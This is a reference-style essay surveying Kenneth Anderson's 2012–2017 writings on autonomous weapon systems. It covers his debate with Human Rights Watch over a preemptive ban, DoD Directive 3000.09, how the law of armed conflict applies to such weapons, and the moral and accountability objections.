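# Kenneth Anderson on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict

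## Anderson, the 2012 dispute and the meaning of "autonomous weapon"

Kenneth Anderson is an American law professor who writes about the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought. Between 2012 and 2017 he published a series of texts on autonomous weapon systems, most with Matthew Waxman of Columbia Law School. Anderson uses the US Department of Defense's definition of these systems as weapons that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". He and Waxman argued that existing law covers such weapons, and that governments should work out in detail how it applies as the technology develops. They opposed a preemptive ban, a treaty that prohibits a kind of weapon before it is in general use. Their main opponent was Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation that called for such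 a treaty in November 2012.

Anderson became head of Human Rights Watch's arms division in 1991, according to Carnegie Council's undated profile, *Kenneth Anderson*, then served as general counsel of the Open Society Institute and joined the law faculty of American University in Washington in 1996. His American University faculty page, *Kenneth Anderson*, still listed him as a professor in March 2026, with subjects including business law, the law of war and the regulation of robotics and AI. It also listed him as book review editor of the national security website Lawfare. Older biographies include fellowships at the Hoover Institution and Brookings, which the faculty page omits. Before working on the subject, Waxman held senior policy posts at the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council.

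Anderson and Waxman finished a draft of their first essay, *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), in April 2012, seven months before the campaign for a ban began. It explains the problem to lay readers and advises the US government on policy. After the campaign began, they expanded the essay into *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), which responds directly to the arguments for a ban and proposes codes of conduct that would grow out of existing law. That year they also wrote in Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the question was how, not whether, to regulate these weapons. With the Israeli lawyer Daniel Reisner, they then wrote "Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems" (2014), which makes the legal case for an academic readership. Anderson and Waxman's *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International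 Law* (2017) surveys the debate for an Oxford handbook on law and technology.

Writing alone, Anderson (2017) asked in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?* why diplomats were rushing towards a treaty on weapons he considered hypothetical, but not on the cyber-weapons that states were already using. That article and the handbook chapter are his last known publications on the subject, so his views on the weapons of the 2020s are not on record.

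### Two documents in one week

On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. The 50-page report, as Harvard Law School summarized it, urged governments to ban fully autonomous weapons because of the danger to civilians. A week later, in *Human Rights Watch Report on Autonomous Weapons*, Anderson listed the three demands that *Losing Humanity* made of states. They should prohibit by treaty the development, production and use of these weapons, pass national laws to the same effect, and start reviewing "technologies and components that could lead to fully autonomous weapons" from the very beginning of development through testing.

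The demand about components troubled Anderson most. Writing on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy in December 2012, he complained that the report left it unclear whether these reviews would cover only weapons programmes or robotics in general. His worry was fair, because a vision system for a driverless car could plausibly "lead to" a weapon that finds its own targets. In another post on the blog (2013), he wrote that by April 2013 people at Human Rights Watch had told him in conversation that they did not want the ban read in extreme ways. He replied that only a written statement would count. A footnote in *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), published that month by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, the Harvard clinic, provided part of such a statement. It says that a ban on developing fully autonomous weapons would not be a ban on all autonomous robotics, or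 even on all autonomous weapons. It remained unclear how reviewers would decide which components fell under the ban.

On 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity*, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, signed by Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) is an administrative document whose stated aim is to make failures that lead to "unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful. Its central requirement is that designers leave commanders and operators able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording that, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, the Pentagon kept when it revised the directive in 2023. The 2012 text then sorts weapons by how much scrutiny they need. The ordinary approval process is enough for:

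- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a human operator has selected;
- human-supervised autonomous weapons that defend manned bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they do not select people as targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as some kinds of electronic attack, against equipment.

Anything else needs approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before it goes into service. Those officials must be satisfied about human judgment, safety features, realistic testing, training and legality. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive all of these conditions except the legal review.

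### A review process or a moratorium

Anderson saw the directive as a "review and regulatory process". States must already check whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it, and in his account the Pentagon was extending its own version of that check back to the start of research. The purposes included ensuring that any autonomy in a weapon was intentional, and that the weapon was lawful and would work as advertised in its intended setting.

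Human Rights Watch and the clinic interpreted the same directive as "in effect a moratorium". It mentions autonomous weapons without human supervision only in connection with non-lethal force, so they concluded that it prohibited such weapons from using lethal force and that the three senior signatures waived the prohibition. They also thought the prohibition was temporary, because the Pentagon had to reissue, cancel or recertify the directive within five years or it would expire in November 2022. They praised the supposed prohibition, listed its loopholes and asked the United States to make it permanent.

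The directive's text favours Anderson. No sentence in it forbids a lethal autonomous weapon, and Human Rights Watch treated a list of what can go through ordinary channels as a list of what is allowed. The word "waiver" appears only in connection with the conditions that the senior officials must check. The expiry clause cites a general Pentagon instruction on directives, and expiry would have removed the extra layer of approval, which would be unusual for a moratorium. Even a supporter of a ban read the directive this way at the time. In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an academic group that campaigns against these weapons, Gubrud (2012) called it at first glance "a stony rejection" of the ban and saw a presumption that the United States would go ahead.

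Human Rights Watch had a point about the directive's practical effect. An office that wanted to build a robot that would hunt enemy soldiers on its own had to persuade three of the Pentagon's most senior officials twice. Whether that amounts to a moratorium depends on how readily those officials give approval, which the directive's wording doesn't specify.

The directive's wording also does not settle what "appropriate" means. Anderson conceded in December 2012 that one could see the term as a sensible way to cover many different systems or as "a weasel-word that can mean anything to anybody". Human Rights Watch and the clinic asked whether one operator supervising a dozen weapons, with only the power to stop them, could exercise an appropriate level of judgment, a question the directive does not answer. Anderson and Waxman later described the two camps as "ships passing in the night", because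 the Pentagon was managing the weapons then in development, while Human Rights Watch was trying to prevent weapons that might exist decades later.

### Whose definition

Despite their dispute, the two camps defined "autonomous weapon" in similar ways. Anderson and Waxman noted in 2017 that both definitions depend on whether a human operator can realistically override the machine once it is selecting and attacking targets.

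Human Rights Watch sorts weapons by the operator's place in a "loop". A human is in the loop if the weapon cannot attack until a person approves, on the loop if it attacks unless a person vetoes, and out of the loop if nobody can realistically do either. Its term "fully autonomous weapon" covers every weapon with the human out of the loop, as well as weapons with a human nominally on the loop whose supervision is so limited that the veto means little. The Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" is broader and covers any weapon that can select and engage targets by itself, however well someone supervises it.

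The definitions classify missile defences differently. Israel's Iron Dome and the US Navy's Phalanx gun can shoot down incoming munitions faster than a person could decide to. Anderson and Waxman, using the Pentagon's definition, listed both in 2013 as existing autonomous weapon systems. Human Rights Watch and the clinic called them "automatic", because they run through a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment, and left them outside the proposed ban. That exemption fits poorly with the rule about nominal supervision, since an operator with a few seconds to stop a salvo has little chance to veto it. Phalanx is exempt because it shoots at missiles in a predictable setting, largely regardless of how well humans oversee it.

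Anderson relied on this in 2017. He wrote that the operators of such systems are sometimes on the loop only in a "decorative" way, so some of these weapons are already fully autonomous in practice, and that nobody seriously disputes that they are lawful in the settings they were built for. He concluded that anyone who wants new law carries a heavy burden. The argument shows that a weapon is not unlawful merely because its operator's veto is only nominal, but it is much less informative about weapons that would select people as targets in a town.

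He also uses his terms inconsistently. In the same article he wrote that, in the Pentagon's sense of "fully autonomous", these weapons did not yet exist. The directive never uses that phrase, and its definition of an autonomous weapon expressly includes supervised weapons of the kind he and Waxman had counted as existing in 2013. Some of the disagreement over whether autonomous weapons already existed comes from the word "fully".

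### Why landmines do not count

When Anderson posted his first reply to *Losing Humanity*, a reader objected that sea mines, which have been around since the American Civil War, are technically fully autonomous weapons. If a mine is an autonomous weapon, then the 1990s movement to ban antipersonnel landmines, which the campaign took as its model, already set a precedent for banning one.

Anderson and Waxman answered by asking what "select" means. If it means only that something sets the weapon off, then a landmine selects its victim, because pressure or movement triggers it with no human involved. They read the word as "selection among" targets, which requires the machine to compute something and reach a targeting decision. A mine does neither and, in Anderson's phrase, does not "undertake" to target anything. The directive also excludes mines.

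The distinction reflects a real difference in what can go wrong. Nobody can aim a landmine, and it detonates whether a soldier or a child steps on it. Anderson considered this an old problem that the law of weapons can already handle. With an autonomous weapon, he feared that its makers would promise more than its software could deliver and that soldiers would trust it too much. But the distinction is less sharp than he and Waxman made it sound, because a sea mine that detonates only at the sound of a certain class of ship crudely selects among targets.

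### One robot, automated by steps

Anderson and Waxman say throughout their joint work that autonomy arrives gradually, and they illustrated this with small armed robots that scout ahead of peacekeepers facing snipers and ambushes in a city. At first the robot looks for the signatures of certain enemy weapons and alerts a human operator, who decides whether to fire. In 2012 they cited a sentry robot on South Korea's northern border that worked this way. In the next version the robot starts the attack itself and the human can only veto it. The 2013 essay adds another stage, in which the robot targets and fires by itself but requests higher authorisation when it estimates that civilian harm will exceed a set level. In any of these versions, the operator may be far from the battlefield.

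The two sets of definitions would sort these versions as follows.

| What the robot does | 2012 directive | Human Rights Watch |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a human, who fires | Semi-autonomous; ordinary approval | Human in the loop; outside the ban |
| Fires unless a human vetoes | Autonomous; senior approval, because it selects people as targets | Human on the loop; banned if the veto is not realistic |
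| Fires alone, but asks when expected civilian harm is high | Autonomous; senior approval | Human out of the loop except when the robot asks; banned |

Anderson and Waxman also explained what would push an army from one version to the next. An enemy can jam or hack the radio link between robot and operator, and one remedy is to cut the link and let the robot run on its own programming. The directive, issued seven months after their draft, says that an unmanned semi-autonomous weapon that loses communications must not begin selecting targets that no authorised human has chosen. An army could still give a weapon that ability, but only as a deliberate decision approved by three senior officials.

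The last version of the robot has to estimate how many civilians an attack would harm to determine whether it needs human permission. In their 2017 chapter, Anderson and Waxman acknowledged that no weapon could do this as part of its own targeting decisions, and that research towards it was still theoretical. They also mentioned a simpler variant that brings in a human whenever it identifies any civilians, though it would still have to be able to recognise them.

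From examples like this they concluded that autonomy is a matter of degree and belongs to the machine and its operator together. They noted in 2012 that the US Navy's Aegis air defence system has four levels of human control, and that at the highest level of automation it acts without human intervention. The hardware is the same at every level. A person who has a real veto when watching one robot may have none when watching a network of them at machine speed, and much depends on training and on orders from above. They therefore wanted lawyers to examine what the machine and the operator do in each system and how the two interact. Applying Human Rights Watch's rule about nominal supervision requires the same inquiry, since nobody can tell from the hardware alone whether a veto is real. Both approaches are difficult to apply because the military that owns the weapon holds most of the evidence,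 such as how many weapons one operator watches and how many seconds there are to object.

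## Whether autonomy makes a weapon unlawful

The law of armed conflict includes weapons law, which determines whether a weapon is lawful at all, and targeting law, which governs each use of it. A rifle is a lawful weapon, but a soldier who shoots a civilian with it still breaks targeting law. Anderson and his co-authors argued that autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful. In their view, whether a particular use is lawful depends on what the machine can do and where its owners send it.

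### Weapons law

*Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, 2014) sets out three rules of weapons law, all found in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

The first rule forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which Article 51(4)(b) of the protocol describes as means of combat that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". (Anderson and Waxman cited the rule in 2013 as "Article 54(b)(4)", which does not exist.) Since people can misuse almost any weapon, Anderson and Waxman judged a weapon by the uses its makers designed it for. An autonomous weapon satisfies the rule if it can act on information reliable enough to strike lawful targets.

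The second rule, in Article 35(2), prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The standard example is a shell filled with glass, because X-rays cannot detect glass in a wound. The rule protects only combatants. It concerns what a weapon does to the body, so it applies the same way whether a person or a computer chose the target.

The third rule, in Article 51(4)(c), covers weapons whose effects nobody can control, such as a virus that spreads freely. The 2013 essay omitted this rule, although autonomy seems most likely to break it. A machine that learns, or that works with probabilities, may make unpredictable choices. Anderson and colleagues answered in a footnote that the rule concerns a weapon's effects, and that an unpredictable decision is not an uncontrollable effect. The protocol's wording supports them. A robot with a rifle may shoot the wrong man, but the harm does not spread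 from him to others as a virus would.

That answer does not address the first rule. Operators who cannot tell what sort of target a machine will pick can hardly claim to be directing it at a specific military objective. Unpredictability could therefore make some autonomous weapons unlawful, but only those too erratic to aim.

Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College and his colleague Jeffrey Thurnher, an army officer, reached the same general conclusion. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), they called the likelihood that an autonomous weapon would be unlawful in itself "very low". They compared such weapons to the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. The missiles were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city, so firing them at cities was unlawful, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. Anderson wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy that the pair had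 the law right, "and quite clearly so". The 2014 article says that it generally follows their approach to the first rule, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

Schmitt and Thurnher also described an autonomous weapon that would be unlawful everywhere. An anti-personnel weapon built for use in towns is indiscriminate by nature if it cannot tell civilians from combatants. A weapon with the same defect is not indiscriminate by nature if its makers intend it for places without civilians and its operators can confine it to them. The operators would arguably also have to limit when they use it, since few places are always free of civilians.

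In 2013, Anderson and Waxman predicted that someone, "maybe in China, maybe in Russia", would sell a similar weapon for city fighting, one that targets whoever is shooting and takes no account of the civilians nearby. They wrote that the United States and its allies would not consider it legal, and that weapons like it are much easier to build than lawful ones. Their position therefore allows that many autonomous weapons could be unlawful, though not because they are autonomous.

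### One weapon, at sea and in a city

A weapon that passes the first test must still meet the rules of targeting law every time someone uses it. Distinction, in Article 48, requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones. Anderson and colleagues imagined autonomous aircraft fighting each other over the open ocean, where there are few civilians to mistake for the enemy. They thought distinction would be very difficult for a fully autonomous weapon in a city where fighters and residents mix, so using the same weapon there could be unlawful even if it was lawful over the ocean.

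Proportionality, in Article 51(5)(b), also depends on the setting. Over the ocean there is usually no civilian harm to weigh. In a city the attacker must weigh expected civilian harm against expected military advantage, which are different kinds of things, and there is no accepted formula for comparing them. Some military lawyers reason from earlier cases. US forces use software to estimate how many civilians a strike may harm, based on the weapon's precision and blast and the construction of nearby buildings, but a commander decides whether the target justifies that harm.

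Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, thought that a machine could make the estimate about as reliably as the existing method, but doubted that machines would soon be able to judge military advantage. He proposed that a person set in advance the most civilian harm acceptable in destroying, say, a tank. The figure would have to be very low, but software could raise it if the tank was part of a larger force or was heading for the front. A human would therefore make the hardest judgment before the attack, and that judgment would be only as good as the person's guess about what the machine will encounter.

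The law also requires precautions in attack, under Article 57. Anderson and colleagues assigned most of this duty to commanders, who choose the weapon and plan the operation. They conceded that a fully autonomous weapon would probably also have to be able to break off an attack, and that precautions might be the hardest rule for it to meet where civilians are present. Schmitt drew a stricter conclusion from the article's requirement that attackers choose the feasible means that will do the least harm to civilians. He argued that using an autonomous weapon is illegal if a human-controlled one would work as well, with less expected harm to civilians and no significant risk to its operator. The same requirement favours the autonomous weapon when it is the one expected to do less harm.

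Anderson and his co-authors stressed that commanders would still make many of the legal judgments, since they decide whether to send a weapon into a given place and with what settings. This is convincing for a missile defence battery that guards one ship for a few minutes, but less so for a robot that patrols a town all day, because the commander's information may be out of date within hours.

### What 95% accuracy means in a crowd

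The following calculation, which is not Anderson's, illustrates how much the setting matters. Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts people into combatants and civilians, correctly flags 95% of combatants and wrongly flags 5% of civilians. The table gives the average result in two places.

| | 10 combatants, 990 civilians | 10 combatants, 1 civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants flagged | 9.5 | 9.5 |
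| Civilians flagged | 49.5 | 0.05 |
| Share of flagged people who are combatants | 16% | 99.5% |

The classifier is equally accurate in both places, but about five out of six people it flags in the town are civilians, because a much larger share of the people there are civilians. It would have to wrongly flag only about one civilian in 2,000, instead of one in 20, for 95% of the people it flags in the town to be combatants, assuming it still caught 95% of the combatants.

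The real difference is probably larger, since smoke, walls and crowds would also make the sensors less accurate in a city. Error rates may also differ between groups of civilians. Human Rights Watch has argued that developers' biases, including in their choice of training data, could influence a weapon's decisions. But a machine that watches someone for an hour may do better than one that takes a single look. The same calculation applies to human soldiers, so the example counts against any weapon or soldier with this error rate in a crowded town.

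Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the confidence threshold, the level of certainty at which the machine may fire, but the machine will then overlook more combatants. Anderson and Waxman called the choice of threshold an important legal, ethical and policy question, and expected the answer to vary with the mission. Under Article 50(1) of the protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, but the protocol sets no numerical threshold. Schmitt interpreted "doubt" as the degree of doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hesitate, and thought that more doubt was tolerable in heavy fighting than in a quiet area. He admitted that a standard based on human reasonableness would be hard to turn into code.

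The share of flagged people who are combatants also depends on how many civilians are present. If engineers test the classifier on equal numbers of combatants and civilians, 95% of the people it flags will be combatants. In the town, only 16% will be, with the same program and the same threshold. An operator would need to know roughly how many civilians are around, and that number changes as people flee or come home.

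For the near term, Anderson and Waxman proposed avoiding most of this with a hard rule. The weapon may not fire, or must get human approval first, if it identifies any person within a set distance of the target. This is much easier to build than the version in their 2017 chapter that has to identify civilians, because the machine only has to recognise a human being. It can still fail if a wall hides someone from the sensors.

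The rule is also very restrictive. It suits weapons that shoot at missiles or unmanned vehicles. But the robot that Anderson and Waxman imagined scouting for peacekeepers is meant to deal with snipers, and because snipers are people, the rule would never let it shoot one without asking permission. The authors accepted that early weapons would be "much more circumscribed" than the law requires. The rule is good support for the view that some autonomous weapons can be lawful now, but it leaves open whether one that hunts people ever could be.

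### Whether machines could ever comply

*Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch's 2012 call for a ban, described an "initial evaluation" in which fully autonomous weapons "would appear to be incapable" of complying with key principles of the law of armed conflict. The next sentence stated without qualification that they would be unable to follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and military necessity.

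Anderson and Waxman took this as a claim about all future machines and objected that nobody could know that. They thought it "quite possible" that autonomous weapons would never meet the legal standard. But research on machine decision-making was only a couple of decades old, they wrote, and gave no solid basis for predicting that it would fail. They agreed with the roboticist Ronald Arkin that compliance should be treated as a hypothesis and tested by trying to build machines that comply.

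Writing alone on The Volokh Conspiracy in April 2013, Anderson was blunter. He asked whether Human Rights Watch was predicting fifty, a hundred or two hundred years ahead, and what gave human rights monitors any special ability to see the future of technology. He also offered them a better argument, though he disagreed with it, that a ban was justified as a precaution because disaster was overwhelmingly likely and any benefit improbable. This would be harder to dismiss because it requires only a judgment about risk.

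Schmitt also objected on legal grounds that if these weapons could not meet the standards that *Losing Humanity* cited, they would already be unlawful and no new treaty would be needed. A weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets is not unlawful in itself, because its owners could still use it against tanks in a remote desert. This is a good answer to the claim that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, but it does little to address the danger to people in a town, where such a weapon is unlawful on Schmitt's own account.

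Schmitt's factual case is weaker. He pointed out that modern sensors can measure an object's shape, size and speed, and identify its engine and what it is made of. That works well for recognising a tank, but much less well for telling whether a man in a doorway is a fighter. He also recalled that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was diving at them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. The incident shows that frightened people can misread good data, but not that the computers would have recognised an airliner, since they were right only about its change in altitude.

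Tom Malinowski, then at Human Rights Watch, made the most concrete case for doubt in a guest post published by Wittes (2013), *Tom Malinowski Ups the Game in Lawfare's Discussion of Killer Robots*. A supporter of limited autonomy had suggested letting robots attack soldiers they could recognise by uniform and insignia. Malinowski replied that such a robot might meet children wearing jackets taken from dead soldiers, or that the enemy might abandon its armoured vehicles and seize pickup trucks while civilians were fleeing in their own pickups. The robots would then have to shut down or improvise. He argued that people can adapt to such surprises but are bad at foreseeing them, as a programmer must.

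Schmitt's proposals include sensors that could identify a child, which would help protect the children by sharply lowering the machine's estimate of the likelihood that the target was a combatant. But somebody has to think of each such fix beforehand. The rule about doubt may not help either, because a program that relies on uniforms would classify a child in uniform as a combatant with high confidence. A hard rule against firing near people would save the children but make the robot useless against soldiers.

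Malinowski could imagine autonomous weapons being used lawfully against incoming missiles and even, "in discrete cases", against people. That put him closer to Anderson than to the sweeping sentence in *Losing Humanity*. He and Anderson disagreed about whether anyone could write and enforce rules that limited the weapons to those cases.

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology and co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, rejected the idea behind the classifier, that distinction is a rule for sorting people into two categories. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross sets three conditions for this: the act must be likely to cause enough harm, must cause it directly, and must be designed to help one side against the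 other. A villager who shoots at marauders to defend his family does not meet the third condition and remains protected, but a machine that looks for people firing guns would treat him as a target.

This shows that recognising weapons and uniforms is not enough, but it leaves open whether a machine could ever weigh such evidence. Asaro went too far when he wrote in 2012 that autonomous systems would have "highly limited capabilities for learning and adaptation at best". AI has since advanced far beyond what most people expected, so a confident claim that machines will never be able to do this is hard to defend. For the same reason, Anderson and Waxman's statement in 2017 that no weapon could assess civilian status for itself is not a guide to what is possible today. Still, showing that a particular weapon can comply would require measuring its error rate in conditions such as a crowded street,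 not just pointing to general progress in AI.

### Whether the treaties assume a human

Asaro made another argument, both moral and legal, that does not depend on how good machines become. He argued that existing treaties were written for people, and that distinction, proportionality and military necessity all implicitly require human judgment. In his view, the law imposes a duty to deliberate about the lives at stake, and even an accurate calculation does not fulfill that duty. He concluded that a human must determine that lethal force is legitimate "in each and every case", and he wanted a new treaty to make this explicit.

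Anderson replied on The Volokh Conspiracy that this was "a thoughtful and creative reading", but that it did not persuade him as a lawyer looking for the law as it stands. He noted that Asaro claimed only that the requirement was implicit. In Anderson's view, the legal question is whether whatever does the targeting complies with the rules, and it is an accident of history that humans have always done it.

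Article 57 of the protocol addresses part of its duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the drafters plainly had people in mind. That supports Asaro, but Anderson and his co-authors could accept it, since they too expected a commander to judge each operation. The article does not require a human to consider every target separately, or limit how long before the shot a human may make that judgment. Asaro's argument depends on requirements like these, which he has to infer from the law's purpose. Anderson's position is the stronger account of what the treaties already require. It would be weaker for a weapon that roamed so long that nobody could be said to have decided on the attack it eventually made.

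### Who has to check

If an autonomous weapon's legality depends on what it can do in a given place, someone has to find that out before the army uses it. Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances".

Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol, so the duty binds them only if it is also customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally. Anderson and Waxman thought in 2013 that the United States "very likely accepts" that it is. A year later Anderson and colleagues, who included former officials of both governments, were more guarded, noting that neither state appeared to have given an official view on the customary status of each part of Article 36. Both states had long reviewed their weapons in a similar way. Yet later in the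 same paper they refer to "the customary law requirements of legal review" as though the matter were settled. Schmitt was sure that custom requires a review of a new weapon before use, but thought that only parties to the protocol had to begin the review during development.

It is also unclear how much a review must cover. Schmitt held that reviewers should generally leave out proportionality and precautions, because these depend on the circumstances of each attack. This does no harm for a rifle, since the soldier will make those judgments. But an autonomous weapon may have to make some of them itself, and on Schmitt's view it could enter service without any reviewer having examined whether it can do so. Anderson and Waxman described a broader review, which also determines where a weapon is lawful and what limits apply to its use. This broader review better fits the words "in some or all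 circumstances". Their argument also depends on it, because a weapon that is lawful only in certain places isn't safe unless someone has established where those are.

Machines that learn make the check harder. Asaro doubted that anyone could verify systems whose behaviour in complex surroundings is unpredictable. Anderson and colleagues granted that people might be unable to predict what such a system would do, follow its reasoning at the time or reconstruct it afterwards. They replied that soldiers already use equipment without understanding its inner workings, and need only know its capabilities and limits. But reviewers learn those limits by testing, and a system that keeps learning may not stay within them. Anderson and Waxman accepted in 2017 that lawyers would have to be involved from the design stage, and that reviews might need new ways of testing software in fine detail.

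Schmitt argued that any significant modification of a weapon requires a new review, and US Air Force policy already required one. An army could freeze the software before the review, so that it used the same version it had tested, and test again after each update. If the weapon kept learning in the field, someone would have to decide how much change counts as significant. Even if the software were frozen, tests would not show how the weapon behaves in situations the testers never thought to include, such as encountering children wearing dead soldiers' jackets.

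## Whether a machine may decide to kill, and who answers for it

Some objections to autonomous weapons would remain even if machines could comply with the law. Opponents argue that only a moral agent may decide to kill, that machines lack compassion, that nobody would answer for a machine's crimes, and that leaders start wars more readily when their own soldiers are safe. Better engineering would strengthen the last objection, since a more capable weapon keeps more soldiers out of danger.

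### Only a moral agent may decide to kill

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who writes about machine morality, argued that only a being with a conscience and a capacity for moral judgment may decide whom to kill in war. A machine has neither, so in his view it is wrong in itself to let one select and attack people, however accurate it is. Asaro took the same moral position. Anderson and Waxman observed in 2017 that this argument rests on a principle that one either accepts or rejects, so evidence about error rates cannot refute it.

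On The Volokh Conspiracy, Anderson answered the moral argument as he had answered Asaro's reading of the treaties, saying that compliance with the law matters more than whether the "package" is human or mechanical. In their 2013 essay, Anderson and Waxman presented this as a duty in its own right, not a calculation of benefits. Any weapon that selects and fires at targets must be able to meet the law's basic requirements, consistently and to a specified standard. They added that Wallach's principle would cause trouble for machines far beyond weapons, and that its supporters must explain where in a gradual process of automation it begins to apply, since a machine may contribute far more than its operator to a lethal decision long before the operator disappears.

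They also relied on an analogy with driverless cars and surgical robots. They argued that people will trust such machines with life-and-death tasks because the machines prove safer, will then expect the same technology on the battlefield, and may even come to think it immoral not to use it. But a car that kills a pedestrian has failed at its task, while a weapon that kills a soldier has usually succeeded, so someone can welcome the car and reject the weapon without contradiction. The analogy works better for bystanders, whom neither machine is meant to harm. If autonomous weapons killed fewer bystanders than soldiers do, the reason for preferring the safer car would apply to the weapon too.

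The proportionality rule allows attackers to kill some bystanders knowingly. Malinowski, in the guest post that Wittes published, imagined a human who picks a lawful target and a robot that chooses when and where to strike, taking nearby civilians into account. He granted that the robot might reach the same legal conclusion as a military lawyer, but he asked how we would feel on learning that a computer had judged the death of someone we loved proportionate to the value of a target.

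His question shows that some people would not be satisfied even if a machine complied perfectly with the law. A victim's relatives may want the decision to have been weighed by a person who understood what the loss meant and could explain the choice. The question is less useful for deciding which weapon an army should use. Most relatives would care more about whether a human officer would have spared the victim, and the question leaves out families whose members survived because the machine made fewer mistakes.

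By 2017 Anderson and Waxman had conceded part of the objection, acknowledging a genuine moral concern that a machine's decision to kill diminishes the dignity of the life it takes. They thought that dignity must give way "at some point" if the machine clearly kills fewer people and does less damage, but did not say how large the improvement must be.

Human Rights Watch explained the loss of dignity by saying that machines cannot understand the value of a life. An artillery shell cannot understand it either, so the explanation works only if the machine, and not the commander who sent it, decides who dies. It is doubtful that a missile fired at a chosen building makes that decision, but much more plausible that a robot that hunts people for hours does.

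As an absolute rule, Wallach's principle would require a human to decide even if many more people died as a result, which is hard to defend. But Anderson's answer depends on machines performing better than humans, which someone has to demonstrate for each weapon and setting. Until then, dignity remains a reason against weapons that select people as targets, though it has little bearing on those that shoot down missiles.

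### Compassion, fear and vengeance

*Losing Humanity* gives the example of a mother who runs after her two children, yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could recognise her fear and hold fire, but a robot might detect two armed people and a third running towards it. Wittes (2012), in *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans*, quoted the passage at length, along with the report's claim that emotions are among the best safeguards against killing civilians. Human Rights Watch acknowledged in the report that there was some merit in robots being free from fear and rage.

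Anderson found this a peculiar argument from an organisation that regularly documents what soldiers do out of fear, vengeance, cold and hunger. In 2014, Anderson and colleagues added that much of the law of armed conflict exists to restrain those emotions. A robot also has no life to protect, so its makers can program it to wait, or to let the enemy destroy it, when a frightened soldier would shoot.

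This exchange conflates two ways compassion could protect people. It may help a soldier understand what he is looking at, as with the toy guns, but a machine might manage that through perception and inference, without feeling anything. Compassion may also lead a soldier to hold fire when he could lawfully shoot, for instance at an enemy conscript who is plainly lost and terrified. A machine that complied perfectly with the law could still kill the conscript. Designers could give it stricter rules than the law requires, as Anderson and Waxman suggested for early weapons, but those rules would reproduce mercy only in situations that somebody had foreseen.

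The argument about vengeance is also incomplete, because the people who choose a robot's targets and settings may feel anger even if the robot does not. Replacing soldiers with robots could prevent a massacre by an enraged platoon, but not one that a commander orders, and Malinowski feared that robots would obey orders that soldiers might refuse. Anderson and Waxman acknowledged that faith in technology may also distract armies from correcting their soldiers' moral failings. They accepted this risk because they thought the law's purpose was to protect civilians and that human virtue was only a means to that end.

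On that view, the answer depends on how often soldiers kill unlawfully out of fear or anger, and how often they spare people whom they could lawfully kill. Unlawful killings sometimes lead to investigations and reports, but hardly anyone records a soldier's decision not to fire. A comparison based on documented conduct will therefore tend to undervalue compassion.

### The accountability gap

A war crime generally requires a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that a robot might kill a surrendering soldier but could not intend to, so it could not commit a crime, and punishing it would achieve nothing. The report also argues that the robot's operator would be directly responsible only if they deployed it intending to commit a crime.

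That leaves command responsibility, under which superiors are liable if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates under their control. Human Rights Watch found four obstacles to applying it:

- The robot commits no crime in the legal sense, so there is nothing for which its commander could be liable.
- The commander may have had no reason to know what the robot would do.
- Nobody can punish a robot, and it may act too fast for anyone to stop it.
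- The commander may lack effective control, for example because communications have failed.

Civil courts offer victims little more. In the United States, the armed forces are immune from suits over wartime combat, and contractors are generally immune if they build a weapon to government specifications. A no-fault scheme could compensate victims without proof of a defect, but Human Rights Watch considered that insufficient because it would not deter violations or condemn anyone for them.

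Anderson and Waxman (2012) answered the basic objection within a week of *Losing Humanity*. In *Human Rights Watch Report on Killer Robots, and Our Critique*, they called criminal liability important but only one of many ways to enforce the laws of war. In later texts, they argued that the law protects people best when it binds a whole side in a conflict, through how that side plans operations, its rules of engagement, and the sanctions and pressure it faces for violations. Individuals could still be liable for grossly improper decisions about design or deployment. Such decisions might be easier to examine than a soldier's, because programmers write their value judgments into code. Anderson and Waxman thought it would be unfortunate to give up real reductions in harm just to ensure there was always a human to blame.

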